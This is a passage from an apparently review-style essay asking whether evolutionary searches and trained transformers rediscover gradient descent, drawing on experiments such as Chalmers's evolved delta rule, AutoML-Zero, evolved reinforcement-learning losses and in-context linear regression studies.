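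A more controlled experiment changed only what proposed and reviewed the designs. *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery* (Loo and Braga-Neto, 2026) searched for networks that approximate solutions to physics problems. Candidates combined five types of block, each from a different family of existing networks. Language models did both jobs in one condition and simple numerical rules did them in the other, with the same blocks, scoring formula, training budget and seeds.

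The language models combined families in 99.8% of 4,817 decisions, and every winner they produced was a hybrid. The rules often selected a single family, such as blocks based on Fourier waves for a fluid-flow problem. The two methods' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable on all five problems. Loo and Braga-Neto acknowledge that their prompt encouraged diversity, which explains part of the models' preference for hybrids.

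This result counts against the simplest form of the search-space view. The searches used the same parts and scoring formula, but produced different designs because the proposers had different tendencies. The size of the effect is uncertain, since there were only three runs per problem in each condition. Still, the result supports the concern that searches may agree because they use similar language models.

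### Networks that grow during training

Designers can also let the size of a network vary. In *FlowGenesis* (Kazanskii, 2026), a network adds and removes neurons as it trains. The method tracks how much each neuron's average activity changes from one batch of examples to the next. If the change stays large, the method splits the neuron in two. If both the change and the activity stay low, it removes the neuron.

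Networks that started with 20, 40, 80 and 160 neurons and learned to classify pictures of clothing ended with an average of 61.6, 53.0, 55.4 and 51.4 neurons, respectively. The share of possible connections they kept differed more, at 37.9% for networks that started with 20 neurons and 23.5% for those that started with 160. Representations from networks with different starting sizes had a centred kernel alignment of between 0.88 and 0.89, about the same as for networks that differed only in their random seed.

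The agreement in size might suggest that the task needs about 55 neurons. Kazanskii's other experiments make this unlikely. Networks for photographs and for news articles also ended with averages of 57 to 64 neurons, although these tasks have little in common. Changing the growth rule, on the other hand, changed the final size considerably:

| Growth rule, clothing pictures | Average final number of neurons |
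|---|---|
| Standard rule, four starting sizes | 51 to 62 |
| No new neurons | 13 to 19 |
| No removals | 121 to 282 |
| Neurons split at random, starting from 20 | 141 |
| Neurons removed at random, starting from 20 | 85 |

Random splitting also gave slightly higher final accuracy than the standard rule (87.9% against 87.0%), so the usual size was not the best one for the task. Kazanskii warns against treating the usual size as a universal preference. The designer's rule seems to have determined the total size in this case, while the starting point influenced the connections.

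### The dispute over grid cells

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about grid cells. Each of these neurons fires when an animal is at any point of a regular triangular grid across the floor. Researchers found units with similar patterns in artificial networks trained on path integration, which means tracking position from speed and direction. This seemed to support the view that the task decides the mechanism, since brains and artificial networks had reached the same code. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported such units in several kinds of network, including some trained on tasks unrelated to space, though they specify that for navigation the training parameters had to be set properly.

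Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the general conclusion in their 2022 paper "No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience", arguing that networks can learn path integration without forming grid cells and that grid patterns depend on particular choices by the researchers, such as the form of the signal the network learns to predict. A reply, "When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators", argued that the patterns are not fragile, because they appear reliably under the conditions that earlier theory had identified and are absent where it predicts their absence.

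The two sides disagree more about what counts as part of the task than about the facts. If a theory has to specify the form of the training signal, path integration alone is not enough to produce grid cells. But a condition that researchers can justify from theory in advance is more informative than one they find by trial and error.

The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) separates some of these conditions. The designers of some early models built in the division of grid cells into modules, which are groups that share a spacing. Later networks formed a module without that built-in division when they learned to predict a signal that peaks at one location and dips around it. Rewarding an efficient code for position can by itself produce triangular patterns, but they point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns them. None of the trained models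 reviewed has reproduced the full mechanism of the hand-built models, which update position using cells that respond to both location and direction. The trained models therefore match the brain more clearly in how they represent position than in how they compute it.

### Where the four views part

Experiments can settle a few questions on which the four views differ. If researchers keep the task but replace the parts, does the search rebuild the old solution, as the task view predicts, or find something else, as the search-space view predicts? If they keep the task and the parts but change the starting point or the order of learning, do the differences last, as the path view predicts? When two systems agree, do their representations match, or only the abstract algorithm? Do systems with different designs become more alike as they improve, or only when their designers also adopt the same data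 and methods?

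## Could evolved learning programs have found anything else?

If evolutionary searches keep finding gradient descent, it may be because few other learning rules work, or because the search spaces people designed contain few others. To tell which, we need to know what other rules a search could have found and how often separate runs end with the same rule. One of the earliest experiments is small enough for us to count both.

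### A learning rule in 35 bits

Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, evolved the rule by which a tiny neural network changes its weights. The network's inputs connect directly to a single output. For each connection, the rule could use four numbers: the input's activity a, the output o, the correct answer t and the current weight w. Chalmers considered rules of the form

Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot).

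A string of 35 bits, called the genome, sets the coefficients. Five bits set k₀, and three bits set each of the others to 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4. If k₀ = 4, k₈ = −2, k₉ = 2 and the rest are zero, the result is

Δw = 8a(t − o).

This is the delta rule, which people had used for such networks for decades. It raises the weights of the active inputs when the output is too low and lowers them when the output is too high. With a suitable measure of error, it is exactly gradient descent for a single-layer network.

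Each run began with 40 random genomes, each encoding a learning rule, and lasted 1,000 generations. Chalmers scored a rule by using it to train networks that started with random weights, usually on 20 simple classification tasks. Genomes with better rules were copied more often, pairs of genomes swapped stretches of bits, and each bit had a 1% chance of flipping. The delta rule emerged in perhaps 20% of runs. The table below groups the best rules from ten runs, where a score of 50% is chance.

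| Best rule | Runs | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | 2 | 89.6%, 98.0% |
| Delta rule with a shifted input, such as 8(a − 0.5)(t − o) | 2 | 97.6%, 98.3% |
| One other rule, identical each time | 3 | 92.9%, 93.2%, 94.3% |
| Three different rules | 3 | 79.2%, 89.8%, 89.8% |

The most common winner, unlike the delta rule, keeps changing the weights of active inputs even when the output is already correct. But the three highest scores all belong to the delta rule or a close variant, so the best rules resemble one another more than the mediocre ones do, as the task view predicts.

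Because the search space is small, we can also estimate how often chance alone would produce the delta rule. About one genome in 1.5 million encodes the rule with a step in the right direction, and a run tests at most 40,000 genomes, so random sampling would include it in roughly 3% of runs. Selection made the rule several times more likely than that, though most runs still ended with something else.

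Chalmers acknowledged it was no coincidence that the encoding allowed the delta rule, and warned that evolving a more complex method this way might require designing the encoding in advance to suit it. In 1994, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier evolved a learning rule for a network of four neurons using a more flexible encoding, a formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. As Real and colleagues point out, the three researchers still supplied the network and its gradients, so the search only had to find a way to use them.

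The number of tasks also affected what evolved. When Chalmers used a single task, the winning rules averaged 89.7% on that task but only 53% on new ones. They had adapted to one answer instead of learning from examples. With about ten tasks, the rules did nearly as well on new tasks as on the ones they evolved on.

### Backpropagation from a short list of operations

In AutoML-Zero, Real and colleagues supplied neither a network nor its gradients, so each program's Setup, Predict and Learn parts had to provide both. The best-known result is a program for backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a multilayer network by working backwards from the output.

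The training data came from "teacher" networks that computed u · relu(Mx) from eight input numbers, with a different random vector u and matrix M for each task. When the search used one task, the winning program stored the teacher's weights. When it used many tasks (up to 100), a program had to learn new weights for each one. The program that won the many-task search follows in full, where x is the input, y is the correct answer, W and v are the weights of the two layers, and η is the step size.

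| Part | Instruction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | W = random numbers extremely close to 0 | Start the first layer |
| Setup | η = 4.1 | Set the step size |
| Setup | v = random numbers near −0.033 | Start the second layer |
| Predict | h = Wx | Apply the first layer |
| Predict | r = max(0, h) | Apply relu |
| Predict | p = v · r | Make the prediction |
| Learn | g = 1 where h is positive, otherwise 0 | Find the slope of relu |
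| Learn | e = y − p | Find the error |
| Learn | s = ηe | Scale the error |
| Learn | Δv = sg | Choose the second layer's change |
| Learn | q = Δv × v, entry by entry | Pass the error back to the hidden units |
| Learn | ΔW = the product of each entry of q with each entry of x | Choose the first layer's change |
| Learn | W = W + ΔW | Update the first layer |
| Learn | v = v + Δv | Update the second layer |

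The first layer's update is exactly the gradient step for squared error, but the second layer's is only approximate, as noted in a comment in the published code. An exact step would be sr, which changes each weight in proportion to its hidden unit's activity. The program uses sg instead, which treats every active unit as if its activity were 1. Suppose s = 0.1 and two hidden units have activities of 0.5 and 2. Gradient descent would change their outgoing weights by 0.05 and 0.2, while this program changes both by 0.1. Both changes have the right sign, so a small enough step reduces the error.

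The difference is largest at the start of training. The first layer's weights are initially so close to zero that the hidden units output almost nothing, so an exact gradient step would barely change the second layer. The evolved program changes that layer immediately. It therefore shares most of an abstract algorithm with backpropagation but differs from the textbook version.

This was a single experiment, and its design strongly favoured the result. A neural network of the same shape had produced the data. Predict had to contain exactly three lines and could use only the three operations that such a network needs. That leaves 27 possible versions, if we ignore where each line reads and writes its numbers. Learn had nine lines and could use eight operations, including the step function that gives the slope of relu and the product that turns two vectors into a table of weight changes. Mutations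 could not add or remove lines, and the search began with random programs of the right length, not empty ones.

Real and colleagues imposed these limits because the problem was so hard. Even when the task was to fit a straight line and programs could use only the necessary operations, just one random program in ten million beat their reference method. The experiment shows that evolution can assemble backpropagation from its parts. But the search had almost no room for any other method, so the result doesn't show that evolution would select backpropagation over an alternative.

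### A wider choice of operations

Real and colleagues then ran a much more open search. It started with empty programs, and Predict and Learn could each choose from 58 operations, with up to 21 lines in Predict and 45 in Learn. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of photograph or two handwritten digits after random projection reduced each image to between 8 and 256 numbers. On pairs of classes that the search had not used, the best program outperformed a two-layer network trained by gradient descent in 13 of 20 experiments.

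The best program of all wasn't a two-layer network. It adds a random vector u to the input to get a = x + u, subtracts the same vector to get b = x − u, and computes

o = aᵀWb,

so it multiplies pairs of input numbers together. To learn, it takes the difference δ between the correct answer and the predicted probability and computes δabᵀ, which is the correct gradient step for this model. It then scales this step to a length of one before changing W. For its final predictions, it uses the sum of all the weight matrices it has had during training. The sum gives the same classifications as the average, and averaging weights is a familiar technique.

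On full-size photographs, this program was 84.06% accurate, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear classifier. Real and colleagues removed its main components one at a time, retuning the rest each time. Accuracy fell by 4.11 percentage points without the summed weights, 1.46 without the multiplied inputs, 1.20 without the scaled gradient and 0.16 without the noise.

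This is better evidence of convergence than the backpropagation program, because the search could have built many other kinds of model. But the gradient is unusually easy to find here because the output is a weighted sum, so the gradient step for each weight is the error times whatever that weight multiplies. The delta rule has the same form. Chalmers's search and AutoML-Zero's open search therefore both found "error times input", a much simpler idea than passing errors back through several layers. Real and colleagues also judged success by accuracy and chose only the best program as a case study, so the 13 successes can't be counted as 13 rediscoveries of gradient descent.

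Even this open search could not find some well-known alternatives. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its training examples and gives a new image the label of the most similar one. A program in this search had space for only 8 single numbers, 14 vectors and 3 matrices, and it had no loops, so it could not store all its examples and search through them. Real and colleagues also stopped any program that took more than four times as long as a plain neural network. These limits favoured methods that process one example at a time and compress what they learn into a few weights. The researchers acknowledge that their search space is still implicitly biased, for instance against techniques that need whole batches of examples.

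The search method also mattered, because a search may be very unlikely to reach a good solution even when one is available. Real and colleagues ran each variant of their search 30 times in a simplified version that allowed only the operations for a gradient-trained network. The basic variant never produced a program better than a plain neural network. With four improvements, including exchanging programs between processes and stopping weak candidates early, 53% of runs produced one.

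### Changing only the task

The strongest evidence in AutoML-Zero comes from experiments in which Real and colleagues started every population with the evolved backpropagation program and changed one aspect of the task. They counted how often a particular modification appeared in 30 runs with the change and 30 without it.

| Change to the task | Modification that evolved | Runs with the change | Control runs |
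|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Random noise added before relu | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes through the data instead of 100 | Step size that shrinks during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Ten classes instead of two | Step size computed from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

In each comparison, both sets of runs used the same starting program, operations and search method. Any bias the designers built into these would also affect the control runs, so it can't by itself explain the difference, and the task must have influenced what evolved. The repeated runs also show how often a result occurs, which the single backpropagation experiment could not. The noise result is the weakest of the three, but by Fisher's exact test a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 trials.

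Two of the modifications were already familiar. Researchers add noise to prevent a network from memorizing a small dataset, and they shrink the step size to make training settle quickly. One evolved program shrinks the step size in an unusual way, replacing it with its own arctangent at each training step. Starting from 0.37, the step size falls to 0.354 after one step and about 0.014 after 8,000 steps, the full length of training. People normally use other formulas for such schedules, so the program matches human practice only in the general method of shrinking the step size during training.

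The modification for ten classes is especially informative because it was unfamiliar. Real and colleagues don't know why it helps. It appeared in 24 runs, so a search can repeatedly find something its designers did not have in mind. This counts against the idea that evolved programs only reproduce what people built into the search.

Every run started with a working gradient method, so these results only cover refinements to it. The noise never appeared in 22 of the 30 runs with little data, so the task made that solution more likely but did not guarantee it. The path of the search may also have affected the outcome.

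### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions and receives rewards, but nobody tells it which actions were right. Many agents learn a value function Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Temporal-difference learning trains this prediction by comparing it with a slightly later one. If r is the reward and s′ the next situation, the agent reduces

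(Q(s, a) − (r + γ max Q′(s′, a′)))².

The maximum is over the next actions a′, Q′ is an older copy of Q, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose Q predicts 5, the reward is 1, the best next prediction is 6 and γ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the agent raises its prediction. Learning one prediction from another is called bootstrapping.

*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) used evolutionary search to find the formula that such an agent minimizes. The search tried about 20,000 candidates of at most 20 operations each. Starting from random formulas, it recovered the temporal-difference formula when agents trained on two tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. When agents trained only on balancing the pole, it found the same formula without the discount. The range of tasks affected how general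 the result was, as in the experiments of Chalmers and of Real and colleagues.

The researchers had supplied most of the parts. Each agent already had the networks Q and Q′, chose the action with the highest Q most of the time, and used gradient descent to minimize whatever formula it was given. The search could also use the discount γ and an operation for finding the largest item in a list. The formula's inputs covered only one step of experience at a time, which ruled out the main alternative to bootstrapping, waiting until the end of an episode and learning from the total reward the agent received. The only information about later rewards therefore came from the agent's own predictions.

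Co-Reyes and colleagues also started searches from the temporal-difference formula. One search found a version that adds 0.1 × Q(s, a), which discourages high predictions and so counteracts a known tendency to overestimate rewards. It scored 3.907 across four training tasks, compared with 2.28 for the original. The next-best formulas in that search were nearly all variants of the same idea, but they came from one population and may share ancestors, so they don't count as separate discoveries.

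Ten repeats with identical parts and the same starting point give a better estimate. Four tied for the highest score. Two of these found the same formula, and the other two found different formulas that were harder to interpret.

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh and colleagues (2020) left more of the learning rule open, letting a search determine both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The rule it found used a form of bootstrapping and its own alternative to a value function. The search used only toy tasks, but the rule also worked to some extent on Atari video games. Because the researchers did not tell the agent to predict future reward, this is stronger evidence for bootstrapping than the result of Co-Reyes and colleagues.

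*DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) scaled up this approach. Its learning rule is a neural network that starts with random weights. The researchers use gradients to improve the rule according to how well a large population of agents learns. The agents make some predictions with no meaning fixed in advance. After training on 57 Atari games, the rule performed well in unfamiliar environments with very different observations and actions, and it matched or outperformed leading hand-designed rules on several benchmarks.

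The *Nature* article on DiscoRL reports that this rule also uses the familiar method of bootstrapping, in which later predictions set targets for earlier ones. The agents' predictions are less familiar. Some are about upcoming large rewards, and others are about how undecided the agent will be about its next actions. The two projects are not fully separate, because they shared several researchers and both used gradient descent to train their agents. These results don't settle whether networks that learn to learn also rediscover gradient descent internally.

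### Many rules for one job

Later evolutionary searches have also found useful variations on gradient descent, but they were given the gradient to begin with. In their 2023 paper "Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms", Chen and colleagues evolved an optimizer, the part of training that turns gradients into weight changes. They started from AdamW, a widely used hand-designed optimizer, and arrived at a simpler one called Lion. For a weight w, a gradient g and a running average m of past gradients, Lion computes

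w ← w − η(sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g) + λw),

and then mixes g into m. The sign function returns only 1, 0 or −1, so apart from the shrinkage term λw, a weight with a tiny average gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. Researchers had used the signs of gradients before. Lion shows that evolution can simplify a human design, but it offers no evidence that evolution would find gradients on its own.

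Searches for biological learning rules avoid that problem because they usually look for rules that use only information available at a single connection between neurons. Confavreux and colleagues have run several such searches, and in a 2020 paper they recovered Oja's rule, a classic formula that makes a neuron respond to the direction in which its inputs vary most. They also looked for rules that would keep a spiking neuron's firing rate near a target. A range of rules could do this, and their method found only some of them.

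Their more recent paper, "Memory by a thousand rules", extends this to networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, in which each of the four kinds of connection has its own learning rule. The degeneracy here is in the learning rules instead of in trained networks, since the searches found thousands of very different combinations of rules that kept the networks' activity stable. Many of these combinations also supported simple forms of memory.

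The contrast with Oja's rule fits the idea that more specific demands leave fewer solutions. Extracting one particular direction from the data is a much stricter requirement than keeping activity within a reasonable range. But the researchers also chose the form of the candidate rules, and for the same task, a family of rules with many adjustable terms will usually contain more solutions than one with few.

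### Language models as a source of mutations

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and its successors use a language model to write the mutations. This makes it practical to evolve complete, modern learning algorithms, but the model's training data may include the published ones.

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of repeated discovery. The searches started from three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN. A language model rewrote up to five components of each (fewer for DQN), trying up to 240 candidate programs per search. The evolved versions outperformed their starting programs on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm.

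The winners often changed how the agent penalizes errors in its value predictions. Squared error, the standard choice, gives very large errors a lot of influence, and a robust loss limits it. For example, half the squared error is 0.5 for an error of 1 and 50 for an error of 10, while one version of the Huber loss, a common robust loss, gives 0.5 and 9.5. Some form of robust loss appeared in 16 of 17 winners for SAC, all 5 for PPO and 3 of 4 for DQN.

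Li and colleagues describe this as convergence between independent searches. No search used another's intermediate results, but the same knowledge could have shaped all of them. The Huber loss appears in the original 2015 work on DQN, and Li and colleagues say that the individual ingredients are not new. Their description of the component that the model had to rewrite even gives the Huber loss as an example of what it might contain. A programmer who knew the literature would probably try the Huber loss early.

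The tests still provide some evidence, because however often a language model proposes a robust loss, a program wins only if its agents learn well. We don't know how often robust losses appeared among all the proposals. If 95% of the proposals had one, then finding one in 16 of 17 winners would be unsurprising. If only 20% did, selection must have favoured them strongly, and the task would explain much of the result. Even then, the experiment would show only that a robust loss works better than the other ideas the model proposed.

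SAC makes two value predictions and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating rewards. Many winners gradually changed the balance between the lower prediction and the average of the two. They became more cautious during training on walking and running tasks, but less cautious on object handling and driving. This difference is harder to attribute to a single remembered recipe. The task may have determined the direction, although no controlled comparison like those in AutoML-Zero tested this.

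Some of these searches depart from standard algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes an AlphaEvolve search that produced a new method for games with hidden information, though the method is a variant of an existing family of algorithms.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to force a greater departure from standard methods by prohibiting bootstrapping, temporal-difference learning and the common division of an agent into one part that acts and another that evaluates. They ran two searches with GPT-5.2 and two with Claude 4.5 Opus. The Claude searches scored much lower, so they analysed only the best rule from each GPT search.

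Both rules learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. One trains the agent to imitate those plans, and the other adjusts the agent by passing gradients through the imagined steps. On a simulated swimming task, they averaged 248 and 220 points, compared with 95 for PPO, the best of the standard algorithms. On a walking task, they scored 1,604 and 1,298, while SAC reached 4,595. These figures come from the best point in training, and the researchers tuned the new rules after evolution, so the comparison may favor the new rules.

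Adding bootstrapping back to one of the rules made its results more consistent but lowered its best performance on all three tasks compared. Temporal-difference learning is therefore not the only good solution to some of these problems. Searches that allow temporal-difference learning may keep finding it because it is easy to reach, and may never explore the alternatives.

However, prohibiting familiar methods did not remove the influence of published work, because the language model could still use other known methods. Sygkounas and colleagues describe both rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms and suggest that this partly reflects the model's limits. The similarity between the two rules is weak evidence of convergence, because the same model wrote both.

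### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would start with a search space that contains more than one good learning algorithm. Before running any search, researchers could write two working programs in the search space's language, such as a gradient-trained network and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They would adjust the limits on memory and running time until both programs fit and scored about equally well. If most searches then found gradient descent, the lack of an alternative could not explain the result.

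The searches should start from empty programs, use random mutations and run dozens of times. Researchers would also need to know how easy each solution is to reach, since gradient descent might turn up most often only because its code is shorter. In a space as small as Chalmers's, they can count the genomes that produce each solution. In a larger one, they could delete a few lines from each hand-written program and measure how often random changes repair it.

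The next step would be to keep the tasks the same and change the parts, for example by removing the step function and the product of two vectors that AutoML-Zero supplied. A program could still rebuild both from simpler operations. Except at zero, relu(x)/x matches the step function, since it is 1 when x is positive and 0 when x is negative. If most searches rebuilt these parts and used them for gradient descent, that would support the task view. If they switched to nearest neighbours or some unfamiliar method, the original list of operations would explain more of the earlier result. If different runs with the same parts kept settling on different methods that worked equally well, the path view would explain the results better.

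Researchers should identify gradient descent by what a program does, since evolved code can be hard to recognize. They could compare each of the program's weight updates with the true gradient step on new data. The evolved backpropagation program would match exactly in its first layer but only roughly in its second.

Replacing random mutation with a language model in half of the runs would then show how much the model's knowledge contributes. Both halves would need the same operations, tasks and scoring, and a record of every rejected proposal. A stricter version would use a model trained only on text that predates the solution in question. Such comparisons are rare. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point to a severe lack of comparisons between the different ways of searching for reinforcement-learning algorithms.

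## Do networks trained to learn rediscover gradient descent?

Researchers can read evolved learning algorithms line by line because they are programs, but when a trained network contains a learning algorithm, they have to work out its steps from the weights. The best-studied cases involve in-context learning, in which a network learns a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether networks do this by running gradient descent internally.

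### Learning a rule from a prompt

Most of the experiments use linear regression. Each prompt lists some inputs x with their answers y, which all follow one rule, y = w · x. The prompt ends with a query, an input without its answer. The rule's weights w change from prompt to prompt, so the network can't memorize them. Researchers train the network on very many prompts, freeze it, and test it on new rules. They deliberately use gradient descent for the training, so the dispute is only about what the frozen network does with a single prompt. Linear regression makes a good test because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, statisticians already know the natural answers.

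Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the correct answer is 6. Gradient descent can start from w = 0 and reduce the error

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²].

At w = 0 the slope is −(1·2 + 2·4) = −10, so a step of size r gives w = 10r and a prediction of 30r for the query.

An attention layer can produce the same number without computing w. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, constructed such a layer using linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer multiplies the query by each example's input, which gives 1·3 = 3 and 2·3 = 6. It then multiplies each score by that example's answer, adds the results and scales the total by r:

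r(2·3 + 4·6) = 30r.

The two methods agree for any set of examples because they do the same multiplications in a different order. Each additional layer performs another step. With r = 0.1, the first step gives w = 1, which predicts half of each answer. The layer subtracts that half, reducing the answers from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, and the next layer fits these remainders.

### Three claims about an algorithm

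Papers on this subject often run together three claims:

- The network could implement the algorithm, because some setting of its weights would carry it out.
- The trained network's outputs match those of the algorithm.
- The trained network's internals carry out the algorithm's steps.

A construction shows only that a network could implement an algorithm, and researchers have found constructions for many algorithms. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives one for least squares and ridge regression, two standard ways to fit a line. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, give another for methods that go beyond gradient descent. Since transformers can implement all of these, we can't use constructions to determine which one a transformer will learn in training.

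Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on problems with ten examples of ten numbers each. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions were almost the same as those of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size. When the inputs were larger than in training, both sets of predictions got worse in the same way. After a simple correction for scale, the trained weights were also close to the constructed ones, and a layer with weights halfway between the two worked equally well. This is direct evidence that the trained layer carries out a gradient step internally.

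This result is weaker evidence that learning systems in general converge on gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a layer of this kind can't do better than one gradient step on this task. The designers' choice of a single linear layer therefore explains much of the result, as the search-space view would predict. When von Oswald and colleagues restored the softmax, a single layer with one attention head could no longer match gradient descent, though a second head could roughly cancel the error the softmax introduced.

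### Deeper networks do better than gradient descent

With more layers, the networks in the same study usually outperformed an equal number of plain gradient descent steps. Their predictions fitted a variant called GD++, which also changes the inputs at every step, shrinking the directions in which they vary most. Plain gradient descent is slow when the data vary much more in one direction than another, because a step small enough for the first direction makes little progress in the second. Suppose the spreads are 10 and 1, and each layer halves the larger spread while shrinking the smaller one much less. The ratio between them then falls from 10 to 5.0, 2.6 and 1.4 over three layers, and a single step size soon suits both directions.

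A network that applied one layer twice matched GD++ in both its weights and its outputs. A network with five separately weighted layers matched GD++'s outputs almost perfectly, but the simple correction for scale usually no longer made the weights match, so the evidence for the deeper network comes mostly from its outputs.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, studied ordinary transformers with softmax and reached a different answer. They compared the outputs with several textbook methods. Least squares finds the best w directly, which in the example is

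w = (1·2 + 2·4) / (1² + 2²) = 10/5 = 2.

Ridge regression adds a positive number to the denominator, which pulls w towards zero and helps when the answers are noisy. Adding 1 gives w = 1.67. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. When the researchers added noise to the answers, the networks behaved like ridge regression with the added number set to the statistically best value for that amount of noise.

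These results show that the outputs match, but several algorithms would produce the same outputs. For instance, when there are fewer examples than unknown weights, many rules fit perfectly, and the deep networks' outputs matched the one with the smallest weights. Least squares conventionally gives this rule, but gradient descent started from zero eventually reaches it too. Akyürek and colleagues also trained small probe networks to read intermediate quantities from the transformer's activity. The probes could recover the equivalent of the example's 1·2 + 2·4 by about layer 7 and w itself by about layer 12. That order is consistent with either method, and the network does not necessarily use every quantity that a probe can read.

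### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Algorithms that end at the same answer can still approach it at different speeds. Second-order methods use the curvature of the error as well as its slope. One of them, iterative Newton, avoids the division by 5 in the least-squares formula by repeatedly improving an estimate M of 1/5:

M ← 2M − 5M².

In the example, the prediction is 30M. With more than one unknown weight, the 5 becomes a matrix and the method estimates that matrix's inverse. In the table below, both methods start from a prediction of 3.

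| Prediction after | Gradient descent, r = 0.1 | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Step 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Step 3 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| Step 4 | 5.63 | 5.98 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's method squares it. With the error measured as a fraction of the correct answer, Newton's method reduces it from 1/2 to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used this difference to test a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 unknown weights. They trained a separate readout for each layer to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. Between layers 3 and 9, each extra layer matched about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the network grew exponentially over those layers,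 and some layers added the equivalent of hundreds of steps. In another test, half the directions in the data had 100 times the variance of the others. Gradient descent then took 2,000 steps to converge, while the network still matched 21 Newton iterations.

This comparison is stricter than comparing final answers, but it still concerns only outputs. BFGS, a related method, fitted in a similar way, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also prove that a transformer could carry out Newton's method using one layer per iteration plus eight more. The trained network can't be following that construction, because its 12 layers would allow only four iterations.

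The architecture also affected the result. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, learned a less accurate method from the same training. It favoured the most recent examples, much like gradient descent on one example at a time. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because an LSTM has limited memory, while attention can access every example.

Later work has largely removed the conflict between the two accounts for linear transformers. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained networks to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes linear regression as a special case. Some networks had full access to the data, some had attention too narrow to use all of it at once, and some had the data divided among heads that worked separately. The researchers removed small weights and rounded the rest, checking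 that performance did not suffer. In all three settings, the networks reduced to the same short update rule. Across ten seeds, the rule reproduced the activity at every layer with an average squared difference of less than 0.0006, which is good evidence about the networks' internal mechanisms.

For regression with a single query, the shared rule is GD++. Lutz and colleagues also prove that GD++ converges at a second-order rate when it has all the data, and they relate it to Newton's method for inverting a matrix. "Improved gradient descent" and "second-order method" therefore describe the same computation in these networks. But the networks had no softmax or multilayer perceptrons, so the result doesn't establish how the transformer that Fu and colleagues studied works.

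### Is it a general algorithm?

A network that computed least squares would keep working on unfamiliar kinds of data. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), Hill and colleagues found that transformers trained on in-context least squares fail when the distribution of prompts changes. The transformers' errors also tracked properties of the training data, which suggests that what they learned was specific to that data.

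This result counts against exact least squares more than against gradient descent. A step size of r = 0.2 gives the correct answer in the example above, but not if every input and answer doubles. The examples become (2, 4) and (4, 8), the query becomes 6, and the same step size gives w = 0.2 × 40 = 8 and a prediction of 48. Least squares still gives the correct answer, 12. A network with a fixed step size built into its weights would therefore also fail on unfamiliar data, as the single layer of von Oswald and colleagues did.

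Transformers trained from different seeds may not learn quite the same method either. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers altered prompts to mislead one transformer. The altered prompts often failed to mislead classical algorithms or transformers trained from other seeds. If they all used the same algorithm, they should share its weaknesses. However, the altered prompts may exploit small imperfections that have little to do with the main method.

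Two 2026 papers on very small transformers show that a match in outputs can be misleading about mechanism. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, gradient descent needs four steps to equal the trained network's accuracy, but the network seems too small to carry them out. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* gives a construction that computes the least-squares line directly. The trained network does not fully follow this construction either, and part of its mechanism remains unidentified.

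### The objection from language models

All these networks were trained only on regression or closely related problems. Language models learn from ordinary text and develop in-context learning without being trained for it. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that results from the regression-trained networks are therefore weak evidence about language models.

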